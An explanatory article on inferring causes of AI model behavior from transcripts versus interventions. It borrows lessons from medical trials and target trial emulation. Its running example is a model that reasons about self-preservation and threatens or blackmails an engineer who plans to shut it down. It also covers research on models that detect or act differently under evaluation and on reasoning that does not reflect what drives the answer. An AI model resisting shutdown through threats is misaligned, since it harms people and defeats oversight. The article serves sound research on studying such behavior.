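# Drawing causal conclusions about AI model behavior from transcripts and from interventions

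## Transcripts, interventions and the difference between them

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and assistants, write text and increasingly act through software tools. Each time a model runs, the software around it can store a transcript, or log, of what the model received, wrote and did. Researchers read transcripts to find out why models behave as they do, and they read most closely when a model has done something harmful. For example, a model might write "I must protect myself" in its reasoning and then send a threatening email to the engineer who is about to shut it down. Researchers would want to know whether that reasoning caused the model to send the email.

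The transcript shows that the sentence came before the email. The order would be the same if the shutdown notice had led to both and the sentence had no effect on the email. To find out whether the sentence had an effect, researchers usually need an intervention, in which they deliberately change one part of the run, let the model continue, and compare the outcomes with and without the change.

### What a transcript contains

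*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system. A log can include the instructions and user messages, the model's answers, its tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and error codes. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before or between their actions.

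Transcripts are longest for agents, which work through a task in a loop. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, anywhere from a handful of times to thousands. Each transcript in the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* is the equivalent of dozens of pages long. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that people look to the chain of thought first because intentions often appear there before any action reflects them. They also warn that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be hard, because its inputs come from the test, the software around the agent and the company that provides the model.

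Leaving out even a small part of a transcript can hide a possible cause of the model's behavior. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that the task was a test. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later. Someone who read the reasoning but skipped the error messages would have missed this clue. Even a complete transcript leaves out the model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word.

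### One prompt, many runs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in everything that stands before the current point, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the prefix, and the process repeats. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, write this out for a prompt p, a chain of thought c and an answer y:

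P(c, y | p) = ∏ₖ P(cₖ | p, c₁ … cₖ₋₁) × ∏ₖ P(yₖ | p, c, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The left-hand product covers the reasoning, where each token depends on the prompt and on the reasoning so far. The right-hand product covers the answer, and c appears in each of its terms. The written reasoning is therefore an input to the answer and can influence it, but the formula doesn't show whether a particular sentence does.

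Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different answers. Each complete run is called a rollout. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) prompted a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to decide whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. On the eight prompts where the answers varied, an average of 46.3% of rollouts ended in yes. Someone who read a single transcript from this set would find a tidy argument for one answer and couldn't tell that the same prompt also produces the other. Macar and colleagues therefore study the whole spread of outcomes by resampling, which means running the model many times from a chosen prefix.

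### What a causal effect is

A causal effect is the difference between the outcomes with the supposed cause and the outcomes without it, everything earlier being the same. For the threatening email:

effect = P(threat | prefix + sentence) − P(threat | prefix + replacement)

In a hypothetical example, a researcher samples 100 continuations after "I must protect myself" and gets 40 threats, then samples 100 after a neutral replacement and gets 38. The estimated effect is two percentage points, which chance could easily produce. Yet stored logs from the same model might show threats in 60% of the runs that contain the sentence and 10% of the runs that lack it. Both results can be right, because the sentence may tend to appear in runs that were already likely to end in a threat.

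The definition concerns rates over many runs, but people usually ask about one run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation supports claims that two things occur together. Intervention supports claims about how an edit changes behavior on average over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have done in a particular run if something had been different remain largely unverifiable. In practice, researchers therefore have to ask whether a thought like this, at a point like this, makes such acts more frequent, rather than whether the thought caused the act. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid even the averaged claim unless they have an experiment or something close to one, and they still follow this advice when statistical controls are in place.

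### Confounders, mediators and selection

A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. It makes the two move together even if neither affects the other. In the interview study, rollouts containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time. Macar and colleagues found that the sentence itself had a minuscule effect, because the reasoning before it had already settled both the sentence and the verdict. (Medicine has a well-known variant, confounding by indication, in which doctors give a treatment to the patients who most need it and the treatment then looks harmful or useless.)

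A mediator is a step through which a cause works. The same researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. They picked out chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question and pasted the chain of thought after it, adding one more sentence each time. The more of the text they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint had worked at least partly through the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same logic to divide a hint's total effect into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that reaches the answer directly.

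An analyst who wants to measure the full effect of a hint should hold confounders fixed but not mediators, because holding a mediator fixed removes part of that effect. A correlation table looks the same whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Time order helps somewhat to tell them apart, because a mediator has to come after the cause.

Selection is a matter of which runs enter the analysis. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic tasks and measured how often its answer changed appropriately after an edit to the chain of calculation. When they kept only the tasks that the model had originally answered correctly, the rate came out 7.4 percentage points higher. With C = 1 for a correct original answer and A = 1 for an appropriate change, the gap is exactly

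Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

and it vanishes only when A and C are uncorrelated. The model was the same throughout, and only the set of runs differed.

Selection can also create a link between unrelated things, an effect known as collider bias. If a model can reach a correct answer either by reasoning or by a shortcut, then among correct answers the absence of one route makes the other more likely, even if the two are independent overall. Pan and Pan derive this case but detected no shortcuts in their main runs, so it does not explain the 7.4 points. Incident reports can mislead in a similar way, because they include the runs in which "I must protect myself" came before a threat and leave out any in which the same words came before a polite reply.

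### Kinds of intervention

Researchers can intervene at five places.

- The prompt or the environment. They alter an instruction, a name on a résumé or a fact in an email, and run the model from the start. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took itself to be under evaluation. When they added a line to its instructions describing the interaction as an evaluation, the sign's frequency on one set of harmful requests went from 5.0% to 94.3%.
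- The reasoning text. They delete, insert or replace a sentence and sample what follows. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have, as with most handwritten insertions.
- A step of an agent's run. They restore the run to an earlier state, including the files and other surroundings that the agent had changed by then, swap one action or tool result, and continue from there. This is a replay.
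- Internal activations. They leave the text alone and change the numbers inside the network, often by adding a fixed pattern that stands for some concept or tendency, a technique called steering. This requires access to the model's internals.
- Training. They train a model on different data and compare it with the original. Donnelly and colleagues used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that emit the sign, then trained further on edited examples with the talk of testing taken out.

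An intervention supports a causal claim about whatever it changed, which may be more than the researcher intended. Retraining may change many things at once. Even with steering, which looks more precise, Feng and colleagues point out that a pattern meant to represent "this is a test" may overlap with one that directly produces refusals. A change in refusals after steering would then be weak evidence about how noticing a test affects them.

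### The words and what they report

"The thought caused the act" can mean that the written sentence affected the act, because it was in the prefix from which the model sampled the email. It can also mean that the state the sentence reports, a motive or belief encoded in the network, affected the act. The state could do so through the sentence, by another route, or both. Deleting the sentence tests only the influence of the words. This is why Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on blackmail in a test scenario, do not treat the result as settling whether the model had a self-preserving motive.

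Text can affect a model's answer even when no calculation by the model produced that text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed models a correct worked solution to a school mathematics problem, followed by a final line stating a wrong answer. The experimenter had supplied that line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of size) adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a model with 14 billion parameters and about 1% for one with 32 billion.

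A model's internal states can also affect its behavior without passing through its written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. They then steered the activations toward or away from a call. At the strongest setting, with written reasoning on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Anyone who saw only the steered transcript would take the reasoning for the cause. But in the one model that could also run with reasoning off, the same steering still reversed 18% to 29% of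 decisions. The rates were higher with reasoning on, which suggests that the text carried or strengthened part of the effect.

In another setting, Feng and colleagues measured how much of an intervention's effect depended on what the model wrote. They suppressed the neurons most associated with statements such as "this is a test", and the model refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of these statements explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals, and internal pathways accounted for the rest.

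Often the state also produces the words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering activations toward a pattern associated with evaluations makes models say more often that they are being tested, though the size of the effect varies by model. A sentence with no effect of its own may therefore still be a useful warning sign, but its absence is weaker evidence. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.5, while the rate of its spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model's activations during one turn of a conversation and removed it before the next, leaving a transcript identical to one with no injection. The model's later responses still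 carried information about which concept had been injected.

A convincing explanation from the model does not settle either claim. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguishes whether a self-report is accurate from whether it is grounded. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, only because it learned the phrase in training. A grounded report would change if the state it describes changed, so testing for grounding requires changing the state. When Lindsey injected concepts into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the models detected and named them about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Even a grounded report might describe a state that did not affect what the model did. Similarly, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can contain enough information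 to predict the answer without having caused it.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model's reasoning usually happens in its visible text or in its hidden states. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) favors hidden states and sets out what each position predicts. If the visible text carries the reasoning, editing the text should change answers the most. If hidden states carry it, changing activations should alter the answer even where the text is partial or misleading. A third possibility is that writing out reasoning helps mostly because it adds computation, in which case other ways of using the same amount of computation should often work about as well.

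## What medicine learned when trials contradicted observational studies

Epidemiologists have spent decades drawing causal conclusions from records of what people did and what happened to them next, much as a researcher might try to do with transcripts. In an observational study, researchers record who takes a drug and who falls ill, but they do not choose who takes it. In a randomized trial, they assign the drug by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. On a few important questions, the two methods have given opposite answers, and researchers could then work out how a careful analysis of records had gone wrong.

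Most of the results below are ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. If people taking a drug had a relative risk of 0.6 for heart disease, they developed it 40% less often than the comparison group. A hazard ratio is read in much the same way but compares rates over time. The range in parentheses after an estimate is its 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the estimate.

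### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy, which is estrogen alone or combined with progestin, relieves symptoms of menopause such as hot flashes. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, and *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* attributes the increase partly to hopes of wider health benefits. Observational studies had reported much less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones. Researchers who pooled these studies in 1998 found a relative risk of 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for the combination.

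Some of this evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study. In 1976, 121,700 female nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a mailed questionnaire about their health and hormone use, and the researchers sent new questionnaires every two years. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* (1991) reported a relative risk of 0.56 for major coronary disease among women currently taking estrogen. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996), in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, followed 59,337 of the nurses and found a relative risk of 0.39 (0.19 to 0.78) for those taking estrogen with progestin. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, analyzed data on 70,533 women, who had 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. Compared with women who had never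 used hormones, current users of any hormone had a relative risk of 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71), and users of estrogen with progestin had a relative risk of 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85).

By then, a trial of 2,763 women with coronary disease had cast doubt on these findings. Over four years, hormones improved the women's cholesterol but made no overall difference to their heart outcomes, according to a summary in the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The summary raised the possibility that the women who chose hormones in the earlier studies were healthier to begin with. But the trial didn't include healthy women, so hormones might still have protected them.

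The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research program, tested that possibility directly. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 at 40 clinical centers. The investigators randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to a matching placebo. The two groups were almost identical in average age (63.2 and 63.3), average body mass index (28.5 in both), and smoking rate (10.5% in both).

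Observational studies had suggested that hormones would reduce coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the trial, women on hormones instead had 29% more of it (hazard ratio 1.29, interval 1.02 to 1.63), with 164 cases against 122. This was about seven extra cases per 10,000 women per year. The investigators stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years, when breast cancer crossed a preset limit and overall risks exceeded benefits. Adjusting for their repeated looks at the data widens the interval for heart disease to 0.85 to 1.97. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of harm to the heart than the 29% might suggest, but even the wider interval excludes a 40% reduction.

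Much of the excess coronary disease came early. In the first year, 43 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed it, a ratio of 1.78. The ratios for the next three years were 1.15, 1.06 and 0.99, and they fluctuated after that. A formal test detected no trend, so the early peak is suggestive but not established.

The hormones also lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by 12.7% relative to placebo. Researchers had expected hormones to protect against heart disease partly because of improvements like this. Their proposed mechanism was plausible and they could confirm one step of it, but their conclusion about heart disease was still wrong for the women in the trial.

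### Who receives a treatment

Confounding by indication can make a drug that saves lives look dangerous. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter. Doctors have 1,000 severely ill and 1,000 mildly ill patients, and they give the drug mostly to the severely ill, who need it most.

| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 240 of 800 die (30%) | 6 of 200 die (3%) | 246 of 1,000 die (24.6%) |
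| Untreated | 80 of 200 die (40%) | 32 of 800 die (4%) | 112 of 1,000 die (11.2%) |

The treated patients die more than twice as often as the untreated, although the drug helps everyone who takes it. An analyst can find the true effect by comparing equally ill patients, but this requires a record of how ill each patient was when the doctor decided whether to prescribe the drug.

Healthy-user bias is the mirror image. People who take up a preventive treatment are often healthier or more careful to begin with, so the treatment looks better than it is. One equation covers both cases:

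observed difference = effect on the treated + (risk the treated would have had without treatment − risk of the untreated)

Without the imaginary drug, the treated patients would have had a 32.8% risk of death. The drug's effect is therefore −8.2 percentage points and the term in parentheses is +21.6, which add up to the observed difference of +13.4. Confounding by indication makes that term positive, healthy-user bias makes it negative, and a randomized trial brings it close to zero.

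The nurses who used hormones were healthier. In their 2000 analysis, Grodstein and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.54 after adjusting for age alone. It rose to 0.61 when they also adjusted for other risk factors, largely because current users were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise as well raised it only to 0.64. So healthy-user bias was present, and the adjustments removed some of it. For the bias to explain the rest of the gap, adjusting for unmeasured differences would have had to double the relative risk, when adjusting for all the measured ones besides age had raised it by less than a fifth. That is possible, but there was reason to look for other explanations.

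### The same nurses, analyzed like a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, copying the trial's design as closely as the data allowed. They treated the study as a sequence of imaginary trials. Each one included women who met the entry conditions when it began, such as no recent hormone use, and compared those who then started estrogen plus progestin with those who did not. The researchers kept women in their original groups even if they later stopped or started the hormones. This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, is common in trials.

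| Source | Comparison | Ratio for coronary heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Grodstein and colleagues, 2000 | Current users of the combination and never users | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | Women assigned to hormones and to placebo | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Hernán and colleagues, first two years | Starters and non-starters | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) |
| Hernán and colleagues, entire follow-up | Starters and non-starters | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |

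The apparent protection had almost vanished. In the lecture slides *Target Trial Emulation*, Mittleman (2026) contrasts this reanalysis with a 2006 study of the same nurses, which compared current users with never users and found a hazard ratio of 0.68. Both analyses adjusted for the same long list of confounders, including smoking, cholesterol and the education of the women's husbands, so Mittleman concludes that a missing confounder is unlikely to explain the disagreement. From the reanalysis, the slides cite only the hazard ratio of 1.42, which covers the first two years. It is fairer to compare 0.68 with 0.96, which is still a large difference for analyses of the same data.

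The change came from which women the researchers counted and when they started counting. Women already taking hormones when a study begins have gone through the first months of treatment without a heart attack. If hormones cause heart attacks early in treatment in vulnerable women, many of those women will be missing from the group of current users. Epidemiologists call this prevalent-user bias, or depletion of susceptibles.

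An example with invented numbers shows how strong it can be. Suppose 10,000 women start a treatment and 10,000 similar women do not, and 1,000 in each group are vulnerable. Without treatment, 10% of vulnerable women and 1% of the others have a heart attack each year. The treatment raises the rate among vulnerable women to 40% in the first year and has no effect after that.

- In the first year, 490 of the treated women and 190 of the untreated have a heart attack.
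- Among women who have not yet had one, the risk in the second year is 1.57% for the treated and 1.83% for the untreated.

A study that began in the second year would report 14% fewer heart attacks among users of a treatment that helps nobody, even though users had 73% more over the full two years.

The two-year gap between questionnaires in the Nurses' Health Study added to this problem. The researchers classified each woman by her latest report, so a nurse who started hormones soon after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next would have counted as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that their data were poorly suited to studying the first months of therapy. Mittleman identifies another flaw in the 2006 comparison. Researchers can't know at the beginning that a woman is a never user, because she might start hormones later. The 2000 analysis avoided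 this error by using only the report at the start of each period, but it still compared current users with never users.

The women in the two studies also differed in how long ago they had gone through menopause. Hernán and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for nurses within ten years of menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the others. Two-thirds of the women in the trial were 60 or older. Hormones might have different effects in the two populations, and both studies could be partly right. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) calls this the timing hypothesis and traces it to later subgroup analyses of the trial. The evidence for it is mixed, since in 2002 the trial's investigators saw no noteworthy difference by age, and both intervals for the nurses include 1.

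Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the nurses' study and the trial disagreed. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a contribution from unmeasured differences between women. But they do show that adjusting the old comparison for more confounders would not have been the right fix, because much of the error came from how the comparison was set up.

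### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

Beta-carotene is a pigment in carrots and other vegetables that the body turns into vitamin A. By the 1980s, researchers had observed less lung cancer among people who ate a lot of carotenoid-rich fruits and vegetables, and among people with high blood levels of beta-carotene or vitamin E. A supplement seemed like a cheap way to protect smokers.

Between 1985 and 1993, researchers in Finland tested beta-carotene and vitamin E in a trial known as ATBC. *The alpha-tocopherol, beta-carotene lung cancer prevention study* (1994) describes its factorial design. The researchers randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 to four groups, which received beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo. Half the men therefore took each nutrient, so the researchers could measure the effect of each in a single trial.

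*The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reported that 876 men developed lung cancer over five to eight years. Men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer (3% to 36%) and 8% higher total mortality (1% to 16%) than men who did not. Vitamin E changed lung cancer incidence by −2% (−14% to 12%), which is consistent with no effect.

The lower end of the interval for beta-carotene was close to zero, so a cautious reader in 1994 might have suspected chance. A second trial, the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), made that much less likely. It gave participants beta-carotene together with vitamin A. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* reports no protection and an excess of lung cancer cases and deaths, in close agreement with the Finnish results.

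The mistake here differed from the one in the hormone studies, where both the observational studies and the trials concerned women taking hormone tablets. The dietary studies observed people who ate vegetables, but the trials tested a daily dose of one or two compounds. Vegetables contain many other substances, and people who eat a lot of them may smoke less or differ in other ways. A high blood level of beta-carotene could be a sign of this whole pattern without being the part that protects people. The dietary studies could still have been right that vegetables protect against lung cancer, since neither trial tested vegetables.

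A later analysis of the Finnish participants, reported by the trade publication HBW Insight, compared their lung cancer risk by vitamin E blood levels and diet at the start of the trial. Men with higher blood levels had a 19% lower risk, and the two measures of dietary vitamin E gave reductions of 20% and 23%. In the same men, vitamin E pills assigned at random had made almost no difference. The observed association was a poor guide to the pill's effect, either because men with high levels differed in other ways that protected them or because decades of eating vitamin E do something that a pill started after 50 does not.

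### Where observation and trials agreed

The hormone trial also confirmed some of what observational studies had suggested. Its planners chose breast cancer as the main harm to watch for because of observational data, and expected fewer hip fractures partly for the same reason. Breast cancer was 26% more common among women on hormones (0% to 59%), and hip fractures were 34% less common (2% to 55%).

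Stroke is the most striking case, because the same analysis of the nurses that had been wrong about heart disease came close to the trial's result. In 2000, Grodstein and colleagues reported a relative risk of stroke of 1.45 (1.10 to 1.92) for women taking estrogen with progestin. Two years later the trial's figure was 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85). Some of this agreement may be luck, since their 1996 analysis had given 1.09 with a wide interval.

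The timing of the strokes may explain this. Each group had 17 strokes in the trial's first year, and the excess appeared only from the second year on. A study that missed the first months of treatment would therefore have lost little information about stroke, but it would have missed the period when the excess of heart disease was clearest. The yearly counts are small, but they are consistent with early events being missing from the nurses' data.

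Larger collections of studies also show partial agreement between trials and observational studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* combined 26 trials and 47 observational studies. Both linked hormones to blood clots in the veins, with pooled ratios of 1.70 (1.33 to 2.16) in the trials and 1.32 (1.13 to 1.54) in the observational studies. For heart attacks, the observational studies still showed a reduction, with a ratio of 0.79. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect real differences between the populations.

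Better design can also bring observational results into line with trials. Some observational studies had suggested that statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against cancer, although trials had not. Finke's *In Praise of Observational Evidence* describes how Barbra Dickerman and colleagues examined the question in 2019 with records of 733,804 people. They specified the randomized trial they would have liked to run, known as a target trial, and when they imitated it with the records, statins no longer appeared to protect against cancer. Earlier researchers had classified people by how long they took statins during the study, so a person had to stay free of cancer for years to count as a long-term user. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because the method guarantees that long-term users survive the early years. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues caution in *"Target Trial Emulation"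 for Observational Studies* (2024) that copying a trial's design does not remove confounding by factors missing from the records.

### Checking a method against an experiment

A researcher with only observational data usually can't tell which of these situations applies. The economist Robert LaLonde tested methods for analyzing such data against an experiment with a known answer in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). The experiment was the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US employment program of the 1970s. It guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months to people with very poor prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts and high school dropouts. Its administrators assigned places at random. Women in the program later earned $851 more per year than women in the control group, and men earned $886 more, in 1982 dollars.

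LaLonde then set the control group aside and estimated the program's effect as an economist without an experiment would have had to, using comparison groups from national surveys and the standard statistical methods of the time. For women, he started with a broad survey group of female heads of household. A simple comparison of earnings after training suggested that the program had cost participants $3,357 a year. Adjusting for age, schooling and race reduced the apparent loss to $2,143. Comparing growth in earnings instead suggested a gain of $3,097. All three estimates used the same trainees and the same comparison group, and the experimental estimate was a gain of $851.

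The survey women had been earning $6,443 more than the trainees before training began, so they were a poor match. LaLonde also compared the trainees with a much narrower group, women on welfare who were out of work, whose earlier earnings were within $77 of the trainees'. With this group, the simple comparison gave a gain of $3,057, more than three times the true figure. The two groups had similar earnings before the program, but apparently would have earned quite different amounts afterward even without it.

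Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba had more success with parts of the same data in 1999, as Imbens and Xu (2025) describe in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. They kept only LaLonde's male trainees with an additional year of earnings history, for whom the experimental benchmark was $1,794. They then discarded survey men who did not resemble the trainees, and their estimates came close to the benchmark. Imbens and Xu write of nonexperimental methods that "sometimes they can" reproduce an experiment, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when.

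One of these tools is a placebo test, in which researchers apply their method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Training that starts in 1976 cannot change what people earned in 1975, so any "effect" on 1975 earnings indicates bias. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data and found that a range of modern methods gave similar estimates once the groups were comparable on their recorded characteristics, but the placebo tests generally failed. The methods all relied on the assumption that the records contained every important difference between trainees and survey respondents, so their agreement could not show that the assumption was true.

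## Writing the causal question as an experiment

The reanalysis of the Nurses' Health Study reached a new answer because the researchers copied the design of a trial. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) sets out this approach as a general method. Researchers first write the protocol of the target trial, the randomized trial that would answer their question. They then follow the protocol as closely as they can with existing data, which is called emulation. If the emulation succeeds, it gives the same estimate as the trial would have, apart from random variation.

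Writing the protocol forces researchers to make a vague question exact. "Does hormone therapy cause breast cancer?" doesn't specify which hormones, for how long, for which women, or compared with what. Writing the protocol also exposes comparisons that no trial could make. Nobody can randomly assign a woman to have already been taking hormones for several years, so a comparison of current users with never users has no target trial.

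### The parts of a protocol

Hernán and Robins divide the protocol into seven parts. Their example is a trial of hormone therapy and breast cancer.

- Eligibility criteria determine who can enter. Women qualify if they are within five years of menopause, have never had cancer and have not used hormones for two years.
- Treatment strategies are the courses of action under comparison. One group takes no hormones. The other starts estrogen plus progestin immediately and continues unless a woman develops a blood clot, a heart attack or cancer.
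- Assignment is how people enter a group. Here it is random, and each woman knows which group she is in.
- Follow-up starts at time zero, the moment of assignment. It ends at a diagnosis of breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years, whichever comes first.
- The outcome is breast cancer that an oncologist diagnoses within the five years.
- The causal contrast is the exact effect that the researchers want to know. It can be the intention-to-treat effect or the per-protocol effect, which is the difference there would be if everyone kept to her assigned strategy.
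- The analysis plan describes how the researchers will calculate the contrast and which measurements they need.

The researchers then look for a counterpart to each part in a data source such as a database of insurance claims. They count an eligible woman who starts the combination as treated and one who starts nothing as untreated. A woman who starts estrogen alone follows neither strategy, so they leave her out. Since nobody assigned the women at random, they also have to adjust for confounders at time zero.

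Some parts of the ideal trial have no good counterpart in the data. A doctor who knows that a patient takes hormones may order more tests and find more cancers, even if hormones have no effect on cancer. Insurance claims may record that a woman had a mammogram but not what it showed, so researchers cannot exclude women with a suspicious result. Hernán and Robins therefore expect researchers to revise the protocol several times, settle on the trial closest to the ideal that the data can support, and explain how the two differ.

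They also suggest reversing the trial as a check on confounding. Researchers compare women who stop taking hormones with women who continue. If starting hormones and stopping them both appear to prevent cancer, at least one of the two comparisons was unfair.

### What the TARGET statement asks authors to report

Researchers who said they were emulating a trial often left out important parts of its protocol. In 2025, a group of epidemiologists and other specialists responded with the TARGET statement, a reporting checklist of 21 items. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues describe in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* how they narrowed 44 candidate items to 21 through a survey, a three-day meeting and a pilot with 108 people.

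The main requirement is that authors describe each part of the target trial alongside how they identified it in their data. For eligibility, they must give the criteria and then the database codes that identified people who met them. They must also state the assumptions under which their estimate is causal, including which variables they think are enough to make the groups comparable.

In the results, authors report how many people they assessed, how many were eligible and how many they assigned to each strategy, preferably in a flow diagram. They give each effect in absolute and relative terms with its uncertainty, and show how much the estimate changes under different assumptions or definitions. The abstract must make clear that the data are observational. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers might think the study was randomized.

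TARGET is a reporting standard, so a study can satisfy all 21 items and still be wrong. For instance, authors might state that they assume no unmeasured confounding when the assumption is false. Stating the assumption lets readers dispute it.

### A protocol for a question about a model

Suppose a model acting as a company's email agent reads that an engineer will shut it down that afternoon. In some runs the model writes in its reasoning that the scenario is real, and in some runs it threatens the engineer. A researcher wants to know whether writing that the scenario is real makes the model more likely to act harmfully.

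Several experiments would fit this description. The developer could make the statement in the prompt, or the model could make it in its reasoning. The alternative could be silence on the subject or a statement that the scenario is a test. The protocol below compares a statement by the model with silence. It is a new adaptation of the framework to transcripts and does not come from a published study.

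| Part | Target trial | Counterpart in a stored log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Runs of one model version on one prompt that have just received the shutdown notice, with no threat so far and no remark on whether the scenario is real | Available if the log includes the full text and the model version |
| Treatment strategies | The next reasoning opens with "This situation is real" or with a neutral sentence of similar length | Partly available: only sentences that the model happened to write, in its own wording |
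| Assignment | A random draw decides which sentence the researcher inserts | Usually missing: the model wrote the sentence in response to what came before |
| Time zero and follow-up | From the insertion to the first threat, the end of the run or 20 further steps | Available if the log preserves the order of steps |
| Outcome | A message to the engineer that graders, who cannot see the reasoning, classify as a threat | Available: graders can read the stored messages |
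| Causal contrast | Probability of a threat with the statement minus probability without it, whatever the model writes later | The same difference, provided the two groups of runs were comparable at time zero |
| Analysis plan | Difference in threat rates with a 95% confidence interval, from a number of runs fixed in advance | The same, with adjustment for earlier causes of both the statement and the threat |

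The eligibility rule excludes runs with an earlier remark for the same reason that the hormone trial excludes recent users. The rule also must not depend on anything that happens after time zero. If a researcher keeps only the runs that finished normally, for example, the statement may have affected which runs were kept.

Runs in which the model opens with "this is a test" belong to neither group, much like the women who took estrogen alone. A researcher could instead use them as the comparison group. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding may be especially serious when one group receives no treatment. The same could be true here, because runs in which the model raises the question of whether the scenario is real may differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't. The model raises that question in both "real" and "test" runs. But the result of comparing them would mean something different,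 because a higher rate of threats in the "real" group could arise if "this is a test" made threats rarer and "this is real" had no effect.

A log usually can't supply the assignment entry. Suppose that in some runs the model has opened an email with convincing details about the engineer's private life. Those details could make the model more likely to call the situation real and also give it something to threaten him with. The runs in which it calls the situation real would then differ from the others even before it wrote that sentence.

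The exception is when runs have identical prefixes up to time zero, so that only chance determines which sentence the model writes next. Comparing the runs by that sentence is then as good as a randomized experiment, at least for the wordings the model tends to use. Repeated runs of one prompt share a prefix when the reasoning begins, but they diverge within a few words, and an agent that has taken several steps will rarely have the same history twice.

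The outcome is easier to measure fairly in a log than in medical records. A grader who has just read "this is real" might be quicker to see an ambiguous email as a threat, just as a doctor might look harder for cancer in a patient on hormones. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the model's reasoning from the graders. If they use a classifier instead, they should check a sample of its labels against human judgments, because any labeling errors will make the measured outcome wrong.

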